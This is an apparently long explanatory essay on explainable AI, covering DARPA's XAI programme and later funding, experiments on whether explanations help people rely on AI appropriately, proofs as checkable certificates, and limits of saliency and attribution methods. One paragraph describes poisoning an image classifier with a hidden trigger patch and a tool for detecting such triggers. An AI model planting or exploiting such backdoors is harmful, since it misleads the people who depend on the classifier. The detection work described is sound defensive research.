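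Berkeley also worked on systems that take explanations from the user. A person could give a simulated self-driving system a written rule, such as slowing down near a stopped school bus, and the system would change its behaviour. Turek reports that such advice made the driving safer and increased users' trust significantly more than explanations alone. Taking advice addresses a question DARPA had treated as extra credit, "How do I correct an error?" It also gives people a better reason for trust than a clear explanation does, since the system has improved.

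Explanation tools also helped people find sabotage. An attacker can "poison" a classifier by tampering with its training so that it makes a chosen mistake whenever a trigger, such as a small coloured patch, appears in a picture. Carnegie Mellon University built a tool that alters pictures so that the classifier's answer changes. The user looks for patterns in the altered pictures that might be triggers, then pastes them into ordinary pictures to test them. By September 2020, a person with this tool could detect poisoned classifiers better than the automated systems of the time. The team also found that an approximate copy of the trigger could cause the mistake, so people other than the original attacker could exploit the weakness.

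### Explaining and teaching

The person looking for a hidden trigger is a specialist who wants to examine the model, whereas DARPA had created the programme for end users. In his slides, Turek distinguishes developers, who need explanations that show the finer details of a system so that they can improve it, from end users, who need help with a decision.

Clancey and Hoffman, of the programme's psychology team, thought many projects had confused these needs. Researchers, they said, often wrote explanations for other developers and neglected how users learn. In a 2021 article, they compared explainable AI with intelligent tutoring systems, programs that teach a subject and adapt to the student. Clancey had worked on this problem since he tried to teach medical students with MYCIN's rules. A tutoring program has to estimate what the student already believes and check whether she has understood.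 Most post-hoc explanation methods do neither. LIME, for example, gives a novice and an expert the same weights, and does not adjust its explanation if the novice gets the next case wrong.

Some of the programme's teams had reached similar conclusions. The Rutgers method models the learner, though it used the same simulated learner for every participant. Dodge and colleagues came to describe explainable AI as a type of education, in which an explanation is something the user works through rather than an object delivered to them. They particularly recommended asking people to predict an agent's action before seeing it, so that they would question the agent instead of going along with it.

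The objection to this view is that many users don't want a lesson. AAR/AI took up to 40 minutes per decision, after a tutorial of 30 to 40 minutes, and people still missed most of the faults. Spending that long may be reasonable for a test pilot who will rely on a new system for years, but an analyst with hundreds of recommendations to review can't spend it on each one. Education is therefore more plausible as preparation for using a system, or as a way of investigating its failures, than as part of every decision.

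DARPA had planned for the programme to end with a toolkit, a library of software that others could use to build explainable systems. The software company Kitware assembled the toolkit and kept releasing new versions of its package for making saliency maps after the programme ended. The library is mainly for programmers. They can use it to put a heat map on an analyst's screen, but it can't replicate the tutorial, review questions or facilitator that Oregon State's participants had.

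### What funders asked for next

Some public funding still went to explaining models. Since 2019, the European Research Council has supported a project in Pisa, also called XAI and led by Fosca Giannotti, on methods for explaining the decisions of opaque systems to the people they affect. DARPA's later programmes put more weight on other reasons for confidence in a system.

In 2022 DARPA launched Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR), a programme to develop systems that combine neural networks with explicit symbols and rules. In a drone, for example, a network might recognise buildings and roads in the camera image, while a separate set of rules determines where the drone may fly. People can read the rules, and software can check whether a planned route breaks them. DARPA mainly wanted assurance, meaning evidence that a system will behave as intended. The check still depends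 on the network, though. If the network doesn't recognise a hospital, the software can't apply a rule against flying over it.

In 2024 DARPA announced Artificial Intelligence Quantified (AIQ), a programme on measuring the reliability of AI systems. If a model solves 950 of 1,000 test problems, a user would like to know whether to expect the same 95% on her own problems, which may differ from those in the test. AIQ asked for mathematical methods that could guarantee when a system will have a given ability and when it won't. These guarantees would not require anyone to follow the system's reasoning.

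A third programme, Exponentiating Mathematics (expMath), followed in 2025. DARPA wanted an AI "co-author" that could help mathematicians work faster by breaking a problem into smaller results and proving them. The work includes translating between ordinary mathematical writing and formal languages that a computer can check. The main goal is therefore to produce proofs rather than to explain how the AI found them. Patrick Shafto, who co-wrote the Rutgers study, became programme manager of both AIQ and expMath.

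Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency also asked for proof in its Safeguarded AI programme, to which it committed £59 million in 2024. The original plan was for an AI system to deliver a solution with a proof that the solution would stay within agreed safety limits. If the system proposed a way to balance an electricity grid, for instance, a checker could verify the proof without knowing how the system arrived at the proposal. The proof would apply to a mathematical model of the grid, so people would still have to check that the model was close enough to the real grid.

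Interest in explaining models returned in the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which recommended that DARPA lead a new programme on interpretability, together with research on controlling AI systems and making them robust against attack. The plan argued, much as DARPA had in 2016, that developers often could not explain why a large language model had produced a particular output, which made such models hard to use in defence and other work where lives are at stake.

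## Whether explanations help people rely on the right answers

In the Rutgers study, explanations made people better at predicting a classifier's mistakes and worse at predicting its correct answers. Meanwhile, researchers outside DARPA's programme were testing whether explanations help people decide when to follow a system's advice.

There are two ways to fall short of appropriate reliance:

| | Person accepts the output | Person rejects the output |
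|---|---|---|
| System is right | Appropriate | Under-reliance |
| System is wrong | Over-reliance | Appropriate |

Measuring how often people agree with a system isn't enough to tell whether explanations help them rely on the right answers. Suppose a system answers 100 yes-or-no questions, 80 of them correctly, and a user decides whether to accept each answer, first without explanations and then with them.

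| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted (of 80) | 70 | 75 |
| Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | 10 | 15 |
| Total accepted | 80 | 90 |
| Correct decisions | 80 | 80 |

The explanations lead her to accept five more of the system's right answers and five more of its wrong ones, so she agrees with it more often, but her number of correct decisions doesn't change. She would also have made 80 correct decisions by accepting every answer. Researchers therefore look for complementary performance, where a person and a system together do better than either does alone.

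If a question has more than two possible answers, rejecting a wrong one doesn't tell the user which one is right. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) gives the example of two people labelling pictures with help from a system that is right only 10% of the time. Its explanations let both people see exactly when it is right, so they accept all its correct labels and reject all its wrong ones. One person, who can label 80% of pictures correctly on her own, ends up with 82% correct (10% + 0.8 × 90%), while the other, who can label 50%, ends up with 55%.

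Fok and Weld also object to judging reliance by how each case turns out. If a person is right 60% of the time and a system 99.999% of the time, it seems sensible for her to follow the system when she is unsure, even in the rare case where it is wrong. They would call her reliance appropriate if she follows the system whenever it is more likely than she is to be right. This is a better rule for her to follow, but the experiments mostly count outcomes because they are easier to observe.

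### Experiments before language models

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested a model simple enough for people to follow. They asked 1,250 people to estimate the prices of New York apartments, and most of the participants had the model's help. One version used only two features, adding \$350,000 for each bathroom and \$1,000 for each square foot, and another used eight. Some people saw the amount for each feature, and others saw only the resulting price. The two versions gave the same price for nearly every apartment, so the groups differed mainly in how the researchers presented the model.

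People who saw the amounts in the two-feature model were the best at guessing its predictions. But they followed its predicted prices no more closely than people who saw only the output of the eight-feature version, even though everyone would have done better on ordinary apartments by copying the model.

The researchers also made up an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model priced it far too high because it added \$700,000 for the second and third bathrooms. People who could see the amounts the model added had the information to spot this mistake, but they corrected the price less than people who couldn't see them.

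A second experiment, with 750 people and lower prices, gave the same result. In a third, 1,000 people estimated every price before they saw the model, and the difference disappeared. In a fourth, with 800 people, it nearly disappeared when the researchers added a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of rooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the model's details distracted people from the apartment itself. The fourth experiment supports this, although the evidence comes from a few very odd apartments.

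Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noted in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that in earlier studies that had found benefits from explanations, the system was much more accurate than the people. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51% of the time, the system alone 87%, and people with the system 75%. With such a gap, anything that makes people agree with the system more often is likely to raise their accuracy, even if it gives them no information about the reviews.

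Bansal and colleagues therefore chose questions on which people and the system were about equally accurate. They recruited 1,626 people online to judge whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or to answer logic questions from a law school admission test. After screening, about 100 people remained in each group. Everyone who had the system's help saw its answer and its confidence, and some also saw an explanation. For reviews, the explanation highlighted influential words or phrases that either LIME or a researcher had selected. For the logic questions, it was a short written argument.

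On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the system alone 84%. People who saw the system's answer and confidence reached 89%, and those who also saw LIME's highlights for that answer reached 88%. People and the system did better together than either did alone, but adding explanations didn't significantly improve accuracy on this task or the other two.

On the beer reviews and logic questions, explaining only the system's chosen answer made people more accurate when the system was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On book reviews, these explanations raised accuracy by about 5% when the system was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suspect that most people could easily see the system's mistakes on that task and learned to rely on it less.

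If people accept explanations without thinking about them, making them think first might help. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this with 199 people, who looked at photographs of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to reduce the carbohydrates. A simulated AI listed the ingredients it had recognised and suggested replacements, with figures for carbohydrates and flavour. In a quarter of cases, it failed to recognise the ingredient with the most carbohydrates. Some people saw the suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to ask for them, wait 30 seconds, or give their own answer first.

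| Share who chose the right ingredient to remove | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Made to think first |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Questions the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

Making people think first helped when the AI was wrong, but they still did worse on those questions than people who had no AI. Everyone who saw a suggestion also saw an explanation, so these results don't show whether the explanations did any harm. But an explanation can fail even when it contains a clue to the mistake. Most people who were shown the AI's list of ingredients immediately didn't notice that the rice on the plate was missing from it.

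Buçinca and colleagues also found that people who liked and trusted the AI more did worse when it was wrong. When they scored the complete decision, including the choice of replacement, making people think first significantly helped only those who enjoy mental effort.

### The combined results

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. To compare different tasks, it used Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, or spread, of individual scores. If test scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, a *g* of 0.5 is a difference of 5 points.

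People working with AI did better than people alone (effect size 0.64) but worse than the better of the two working alone (effect size −0.23). Neither explanations nor showing the system's confidence made a significant difference. But the analysis averaged over many kinds of explanation, so it could have missed a kind that helps.

Whether people or the AI were better at the task mattered much more. The combination beat both by 0.46 when people alone were better than the AI, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI was better. In one set of experiments, people alone identified 81% of birds correctly, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. On fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI. If so, experts should benefit more than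 laypeople from advice on the same task.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, drew on 420 papers, nearly all of them new, for an update that covers only generative AI. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53. In the smaller set of comparisons that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did worse, by 0.35, than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

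This time, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone. That could mean explanations have improved, but it isn't evidence that people relied on the AI appropriately. If the AI is more accurate than the person, an explanation that makes her accept all its answers will also produce a gain. Vaccaro and colleagues call this part of the analysis exploratory. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

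### Whether the user can check the answer

Fok and Weld offer a theory of why explanations so often fail to help with individual decisions. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. For a person and a system to do better together than either would alone, the person has to tell the system's right answers from its wrong ones.
2. An explanation helps her do this only if it lets her check the answer with less effort than working it out herself.
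3. Most explanations describe how the system reached its answer, which usually doesn't let her check it.
4. For many decisions, such as whether a defendant will reoffend if released, no explanation could let her check the answer at the time.

So most explanations will not produce complementary performance.

A maze meets the condition in the second premise. If a system says that a maze has a way out and draws the path, the user can trace it and see whether it crosses a wall. Finding a path herself could take much longer. The path is a certificate, extra data that lets anyone check the answer. It doesn't have to be faithful to the system's reasoning, because the user could check it just as well if a different program had drawn it.

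Arithmetic has similar cases. Someone who wants to know whether 8,633 is prime might have to try dividing it by every prime up to 89. If the system's answer is "not prime, because 89 × 97 = 8,633", the person can check it with one multiplication. But such checks may work for only one of the two possible answers. An answer of "prime" can't be checked this way because it comes with no pair of factors to multiply. Similarly, a path that runs into a wall doesn't prove that the maze has no exit.

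Suppose a model predicts that a patient will be back in hospital within a month, and gives her age, high blood pressure and two earlier admissions as reasons. Her doctor can confirm all three from her records, but they are also true of many patients who don't come back, so he can only check the prediction by waiting. A strange reason might make a doctor suspicious, as when a model for detecting lung cancer highlights a mark outside the lung. But the patient may have cancer anyway, so the doctor still has to read the scan himself.

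Some medical explanations make predictions easier to check. If a model draws a box around a suspicious spot, a radiologist knows where to look. How well an explanation works therefore depends on the particular question and on what the user knows, and "medical prediction" is too broad a category to determine whether explanations will help.

Fok and Weld support their theory with 29 results from earlier studies. They judged that the explanation let people check the system's answer in only five, and all five showed complementary performance. Three of the other 24 also did, but in those three, showing the system's answer and confidence without an explanation produced complementary performance too.

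The pattern is impressive, but Fok and Weld already knew the results when they decided which explanations allowed checking. Some of their decisions are debatable. For example, they classified the written arguments in Bansal and colleagues' logic questions as not allowing checking, though a careful reader can surely check some arguments about logic.

*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) challenges the second premise, because an explanation can be useful merely by being correlated with the system's mistakes. Suppose a system gets 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions about X-rays right. For 12 of the X-rays, its explanation highlights the printed label at the edge, and nine of those 12 answers are wrong. A doctor who reverses those 12 answers and accepts the rest will be right 86 times without checking any answers. But she needs enough past cases to learn that a highlighted label usually means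 a wrong answer.

Fok and Weld accept that explanations sometimes expose mistakes in this way, but think this is rare because systems often make mistakes for plausible reasons. The disagreement is therefore partly about how often explanations expose mistakes, which researchers would have to measure for each system.

Experiments with mazes also show that people can use explanations well. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that people decide whether an explanation is worth the effort of reading. They varied the effort and benefits of doing the task and of relying on a simulated AI, and found that explanations sometimes reduced over-reliance. This fits Turek's report that explanations helped DARPA's users only on tasks hard enough for them to need help. It also suggests that an explanation that lets users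 check an answer may still fail if they have little reason to check.

### Language models and expert users

A language model can explain any answer fluently, including a wrong one. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that conversation and complex text also complicate the usual measures of reliance. A user may accept two paragraphs of an answer, ignore a third and ask about a fourth, and a four-cell table can't record that mixed response.

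In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 online participants a language model's verdicts on factual claims and let them open the two documents behind each verdict. Some participants also saw a written explanation of the verdict or of the model's uncertainty. Participants overwhelmingly said the documents were the most useful source of information, whether the model was right or wrong. They used the documents less when they had an explanation, and those who trusted the system more tended to use the explanations more. These results support Fok and Weld's emphasis on checking. However, everyone could open the documents, so the experiment doesn't show how people would have done without them.

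In ordinary use, people may not look at the evidence. Warren and colleagues describe an earlier study in which people relied less on wrong answers when the model listed sources, but opened any of them only 22–28% of the time. The mere presence of respectable sources may have influenced them.

Some experiments ask people to check a model's chain of thought, the intermediate steps it writes before its answer. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025), people checked reasoning with 73.5% accuracy when it was shown as plain text and 85.6% when it was shown as an interactive graph. With the graph, they were also better at finding the exact step that contained a mistake (85.2% compared with 66.1%). So presentation can affect how easy an explanation is to check. But *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) found that people's trust depended mainly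 on whether they agreed with the model's answer, even when its reasoning was flawed.

Trials with doctors suggest that expertise doesn't solve the problem. *AI Consilium* (2026) reviews several of these trials. In one, Jabbour and colleagues found that systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and that visual explanations did not remove this effect. In another, Umerenkov and colleagues found that physicians were more likely to agree with the diagnoses they saw when a language model explained them, although the explanations contained significant errors.

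Doctors can also fail to benefit from good advice. *AI Consilium* also describes a trial by Goh and colleagues in which access to the language model GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well alone. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors did better with AI than with conventional resources, but the trial did not show that they did better than the AI alone.

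If a system is accurate enough, over-reliance can be hard to measure and may not matter much on average. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which pathologists saw a wrong prediction in 120 of 5,264 AI-assisted readings. Someone who accepted every prediction would have been right about 98% of the time. The AI's help improved the pathologists' diagnoses more often than it made them worse. The trial tested that help as a whole, so it can't show what an explanation would have added, but an explanation could have improved only slightly on accepting every prediction.

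### Scientists and mathematicians

Most participants in the earlier experiments were laypeople doing short tasks for pay. Bansal and colleagues' participants took about 17 seconds to judge a review and about a minute to answer a logic question. A mathematician who wants to build on a theorem may spend weeks on its proof. She knows the subject, and her own work will fail if the proof is wrong. Fok and Weld's theory implies that she could benefit from explanations that would be useless to a layperson.

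We therefore can't tell from the experiments how often scientists rely on AI appropriately. But the experiments show that an explanation can persuade people without helping them judge the answer, and the trials with doctors give some reason to expect this among specialists too.

Scoring people's reliance also requires knowing the right answers, and for open research problems nobody knows them yet. The nearest substitute is to have experts examine AI-generated work. First Proof tests AI on problems that mathematicians met in their own research. In its second batch, two or three mathematicians refereed each AI-written proof. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) used 16 of these proofs, after discarding those from one system that made many errors. The referees had found mistakes in 13 of the 16.

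So mathematicians can reject AI-generated proofs when their task is to look for mistakes. But the referees' judgements were also the standard of correctness, so the results don't show how many mistakes they missed. In another evaluation of First Proof solutions, *RMA* (2026) let experts answer "inconclusive" if they couldn't confidently judge a proof. It assigned at least three experts to each problem and counted a solution as correct only if they all agreed.

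In mathematics, a person may also be right to accept a theorem but wrong to accept its proof. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes eleven papers of AI-generated mathematics released by OpenAI. A checking program called OSVerify found a significant mistake in every paper. OpenAI's review had missed these mistakes, and outside experts confirmed them. The main conclusions still held after the corrections. The *Notes* present OSVerify, so their account may emphasize its successes.

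A proof is in principle the kind of explanation that Fok and Weld recommend, because a reader can use it to check the theorem without knowing anything about the system that wrote it. But *The Shape of Math To Come* (2025) argues that checking a research paper may not be much easier than writing it. It gives the hypothetical example of an AI system that produces 100 papers a day, 99 of them correct. Because nothing would distinguish the incorrect paper, mathematicians would have to treat all 100 with equal suspicion.

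## Explaining a model and justifying its result

An explanation of a model describes what caused its output, while a justification gives reasons to believe the output and need not mention the model.

Suppose a neural network reads four-digit numbers and classifies them as prime or not prime. For 2021 its score for "not prime" is 0.93, while its average over all four-digit numbers is 0.88. A Shapley attribution divides the difference of 0.05 among the four digits, with made-up values like these:

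| Digit | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the output | +0.01 | +0.02 | +0.11 | −0.09 |

The final 1 in 2021 pushed the network's score towards "prime", which makes sense because about 30% of four-digit numbers ending in 1 are prime, compared with 12% of all four-digit numbers. The tens digit pushed the score furthest away from "prime", which is odd because it has almost no bearing on whether a number is prime. A mathematician can learn something about the network from this table, but the table gives her no reason to believe that 2021 has factors, and the influence of the tens digit is, if anything, a reason to doubt the network.

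Now suppose someone tells her that 2021 = 43 × 47. She works out 43 × 40 = 1,720 and 43 × 7 = 301, and adds them to get 2,021, which confirms the factorization. Her check is valid whether the network found the factors, guessed, or relied on the tens digit.

The factorisation is a certificate for the answer "not prime". An answer of "prime" needs a cleverer one, and in 1975 the computer scientist Vaughan Pratt showed that every prime has a short one. For 2027, the certificate is the number 2 together with the factorisation 2026 = 2 × 1013. To check it, a person divides three powers of 2 by 2027 and looks at the remainders: $2^{2026}$ leaves 1, $2^{1013}$ leaves 2026 and $2^2$ leaves 4. Because only the first of these is 1, the powers of 2 must run through 2,026 different remainders before they repeat. None of those remainders shares a factor with 2027, and together they include every number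 from 1 to 2026, so 2027 is prime. (The argument assumes that 1013 is prime, so 1013 needs a certificate too.)

Anyone who can multiply can check 43 × 47. To be convinced by the certificate for 2027, a person also has to follow the argument about remainders or trust someone who does.

"Explanation" also commonly means an account of why something is so. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin points out in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that in machine learning the word refers to how a model works rather than how the world works, a usage she calls misleading. In the everyday sense, an explanation for 2021 might be that $2021 = 45^2 - 2^2 = (45-2)(45+2)$. This shows where the factors come from but doesn't describe the network.

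### Four cases

An output can have an explanation, a justification, both or neither:

| | People can explain the output | Nobody can explain the output |
|---|---|---|
| **People can justify the result** | Euclid's algorithm | A checked proof from an opaque AI system |
| **Nobody has justified the result** | A short decision tree fitted to biased data | A bare answer from a chatbot |

**Euclid's algorithm** finds the largest number that divides two others. It divides the larger number by the smaller, then repeats the step with the smaller number and the remainder until nothing is left over. For 2021 and 1763, it goes:

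$$\begin{aligned}2021 &= 1\times 1763 + 258\\ 1763 &= 6\times 258 + 215\\ 258 &= 1\times 215 + 43\\ 215 &= 5\times 43\end{aligned}$$

The greatest common divisor of 2021 and 1763 is 43, so 2021 isn't prime. These four lines fully explain how a program reached that answer, and in this case anyone who understands the explanation also has a proof. Read upwards, the lines show that 43 divides 215, so it divides 258, and so on up to 2021. Read downwards, they show that any number dividing both 2021 and 1763 must also divide each remainder, including 43, so no common divisor can be larger than 43.

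A decision tree fitted to biased data can be just as easy to follow as one fitted to representative data. Suppose a student fits one to a factorising worksheet on which every number ending in 1 happens to be composite, such as 21, 51, 81 or 91. The tree classifies a number as "not prime" if its last digit is even, 5 or 1. It classifies 2021 correctly, and everyone can see why it gave that answer. But it also classifies 2011, which is prime, as "not prime" by the same rule. The tree's explanation for 2021 is faithful and its answer is true, but the rule gives us no good reason to believe that answer.

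An AI system that writes a formal proof can be so opaque that even its developers have no idea why it tried one step rather than another. But if the kernel of a proof assistant accepts the proof, mathematicians have strong grounds for believing the theorem, as long as the formal statement means what they intended.

A chatbot might reply only "No, 2021 is not prime." The user knows neither how it arrived at the answer nor what the factors are. She may know that the chatbot is usually right, which is some justification, but a good record can mean very little. A program that always answered "not prime" would be right about 88% of four-digit numbers. If she asks for the chatbot's reasoning and it includes 43 × 47, she can check the answer, even if the reasoning had nothing to do with how the chatbot first reached its answer.

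### When the source of an answer matters

Philosophers have long separated how people come up with a claim from the reasons that support it. In 1938 Hans Reichenbach called these the context of discovery and the context of justification. Karl Popper had made a similar distinction in 1934. A chemist may get a hypothesis from a dream, but if the experiments support it, the dream doesn't count against it.

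Duede, in *AI and the Decentering of Disciplinary Creativity*, compares three ways of adding the numbers from 1 to 100. Gauss paired 1 with 100, 2 with 99 and so on, making 50 pairs that each add up to 101. Someone else could arrange the numbers as a triangle of dots, put two of these triangles together to make a rectangle of 100 by 101, and halve it. A computer can add the numbers one at a time. All three methods give 5,050. But Gauss's method of finding the answer is also a proof of it, while someone who only sees the computer's output has to trust the program. So although discovery and justification are different, one piece of reasoning can serve as both.

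The distinction suggests that opacity is harmless as long as a model only proposes ideas that people then test in other ways, which is how *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* applies it to science. The hard cases are outputs that nobody can test in other ways. Imagine a model that predicts a container of nuclear waste will stay sealed for 500 years. The argument that opacity matters here goes roughly like this:

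1. To be justified in accepting an output, a person needs grounds for thinking that it is true.
2. Some outputs come without a certificate, and nobody can test them before having to act on them.
3. Her grounds for accepting such an output must then be that the model is reliable in cases like this one.
4. A good test record shows that the model is reliable only in cases that resemble the tests in whatever ways affect its output.
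5. To know what affects its output, she needs evidence about how the model works.

So for these outputs, evidence about how the model works is part of the justification.

An example with prime numbers shows why the fourth premise is plausible. Suppose a network classifies 1,000 four-digit numbers as prime or not prime without a mistake, and someone wants to use it on longer numbers. If she discovers that it in effect tries dividing by every prime up to 97, she can explain its perfect record, because every four-digit number that isn't prime has a factor in that range. She can also predict that it will call 10,403 prime, although it equals 101 × 103, an error she couldn't have predicted from the test results alone.

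I think the fifth premise is too strong as it stands.

If the new cases are a random sample from the same population as the test cases, she can use statistics to estimate how often to expect mistakes without knowing how the model works. The argument therefore applies mainly when people use a model outside the range of its tests, as they would with the waste container.

How far a model's accuracy on test data can justify its results also depends on the field. *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* argues that such accuracy usually falls short of what scientific disciplines demand, and that nobody has yet established another reason to think neural networks reliable without appealing to how they work. Test accuracy is clearly not enough in mathematics, where a million confirmed cases don't prove a theorem, but in medicine a well-run trial is often the best evidence available.

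### Whether explanations are true of the model

Evidence about how a model works can justify something only if it is correct. One way to test an explanation is to change the model and see whether the explanation changes too. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, starting at the output layer and working down. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so a saliency map that stays the same can't be showing what the trained network learned. In another test, they trained a network on pictures with shuffled labels until it had memorised over 95% of those labels, then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

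Plain gradient maps, which show how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly, passed both tests. Guided backpropagation failed. It calculates gradients similarly but discards negative values as it works back through the network. Its map of a bird looked much the same whether the network's weights were trained or random. Its maps also resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without training. Such maps may have seemed convincing because a bird's outline looks like a sensible reason for answering "bird".

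Later work found problems with the tests themselves. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the results depend on the task, and that guided backpropagation passes the tests on specially designed pictures with several objects. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, showed that maps of pure noise get excellent scores, because one random pattern hardly resembles another. They also pointed out that randomising the upper layers leaves the lower ones intact. If the lower layers don't respond to the lake in a photograph, the lake can't affect the network's output, so a faithful map should stay partly the same. When they blurred the regions that each method ranked highest, guided backpropagation did better than plain gradients at identifying the regions that mattered.

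Randomisation tests can show when a map is unrelated to the model's training, but are a poor way to rank methods. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a checklist for researchers, still includes at least one such test among the results to report, along with separate measures of faithfulness and stability.

The problem also affects methods other than saliency maps. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from an experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found apparent responses to the people's emotions. In a similar demonstration, a simple classifier trained on the internal activity of a language model with random weights had some success at telling positive film reviews from negative ones. The paper recommends running every method on a randomised network as a control, because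 a finding that also appears there is not evidence of what the real network learned in training.

### What an attribution can tell us

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) examines what attributions could show even if they were calculated perfectly. It studies methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if the attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output. It is linear if, for any model that adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function. SHAP, a widely used method based on Shapley values, has both properties. So does Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one.

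A loan applicant may not be able to tell from the attribution for income whether earning a little more would help her. Suppose two lenders score applicants by income alone. Both models give an applicant who earns \$40,000 a score of 0.5, and both have an average score of 0.3. Completeness requires the attributions to add up to the difference between her score and the average, so the attribution for income is 0.2 in both models. But one model's score might rise with income around \$40,000 while the other's falls.

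Bilodeau and colleagues proved that this can happen for any feature if the class of possible models is rich enough, as it is for ordinary neural networks. For any behaviour near the input and any attribution value, some model has both. Someone who uses only the attribution to decide between two kinds of behaviour therefore faces the limit

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}.$$

Sensitivity is her guaranteed chance of detecting the behaviour when it is present, and specificity is her guaranteed chance of ruling it out when it is absent. A coin toss gives one half for each, which already reaches the limit.

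These guarantees cover the worst case, and attributions might work better on models trained on real data. To test this, the researchers trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and used attributions to judge whether increasing a feature would raise the output and whether the feature mattered at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was close to chance on images.

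As a remedy, Bilodeau and colleagues suggest deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model many times. For example, to find out whether a ten-pixel watermark affects the output, a program can vary those pixels and record the results. If the output can't change too abruptly, about 20,000 runs would detect a real effect over 90% of the time, with no false alarms. This tests a claim about the model directly, much as multiplying 43 by 47 tests the claim that their product is 2021.

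*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared SHAP values for 116 internal features of language models with the effects of changing those features. In one of the two setups, the correlation was 0.26 for the size of a feature's effect but about −0.05, effectively zero, for whether the feature raised or lowered the output.

Correlated features cause a different problem. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) consider features so closely related that a model can rely on either. Suppose a lender trains the same model twice from different random starting points. The two versions are equally accurate, but one relies mainly on income and the other on the ratio of debt to income. If a ranking of these features by importance is faithful to each version, it must change between them, so no fixed ranking can be right about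 both. The only alternative is to declare a tie. The researchers checked the core of this argument in Lean and report unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets.

Their preprint has not been peer reviewed, and it wrongly describes Bilodeau's theorem as showing that completeness and linearity cannot coexist, even though Shapley values have both. Lean would not catch this error because it checks proofs, not a paper's claims about other people's work. An unstable ranking can also be completely faithful to each model. The instability matters when people treat the ranking as a fact about the world, or when the official reason for refusing an applicant depends on a random number.

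Even the meaning of "faithful" is unsettled, and two tests of it can give opposite results. US law requires lenders to state their main reasons for refusing credit. A lender's model might refuse anyone with a low income or high debts. Suppose an applicant has both, but her refusal letter mentions only her income. One common test, sufficiency, measures whether the stated reason is enough to produce the output. Her low income is enough for a refusal, so the letter gets a perfect score. Another test, comprehensiveness, measures how much the output changes without that reason. The model would still refuse her because of her debts, so the letter gets the lowest score.

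Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue that such tests disagree because "accurately reflects the model" leaves open what an explanation claims. The letter is faithful if it claims that her income was enough for a refusal, but not if it claims that a higher income would have changed the decision. Which claim matters depends on what the explanation is for, and the applicant will probably read the letter as advice about what to change. Even methods that score alike on a test can give different explanations. *Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (2026), a study of networks that plan delivery routes, found that three attribution methods were about equally faithful by its measure yet highlighted different kinds of features.

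### Interpretable models or tested ones

Rudin concludes that people should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining black boxes. A post-hoc explanation that matched a model on every input would be equivalent to the model, so nobody would need the original. Any simpler explanation must be wrong for some inputs, and users usually won't know which. An interpretable model avoids this problem because people can read its computation. Rudin also denies that interpretable models have to be less accurate, particularly when the data consist of meaningful features such as age or blood pressure.

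*The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) makes a similar argument. It recommends that people making high-stakes decisions always try to build an interpretable model as accurate as the black box, and says that most never try. Its example is from the 2018 California wildfires, when Google replaced the US Environmental Protection Agency's air quality index with a company's proprietary model. But this example is an argument against secrecy as much as against complexity. People could also have compared the model's figures with measurements of the air, which would have been a better check than reading its formula.

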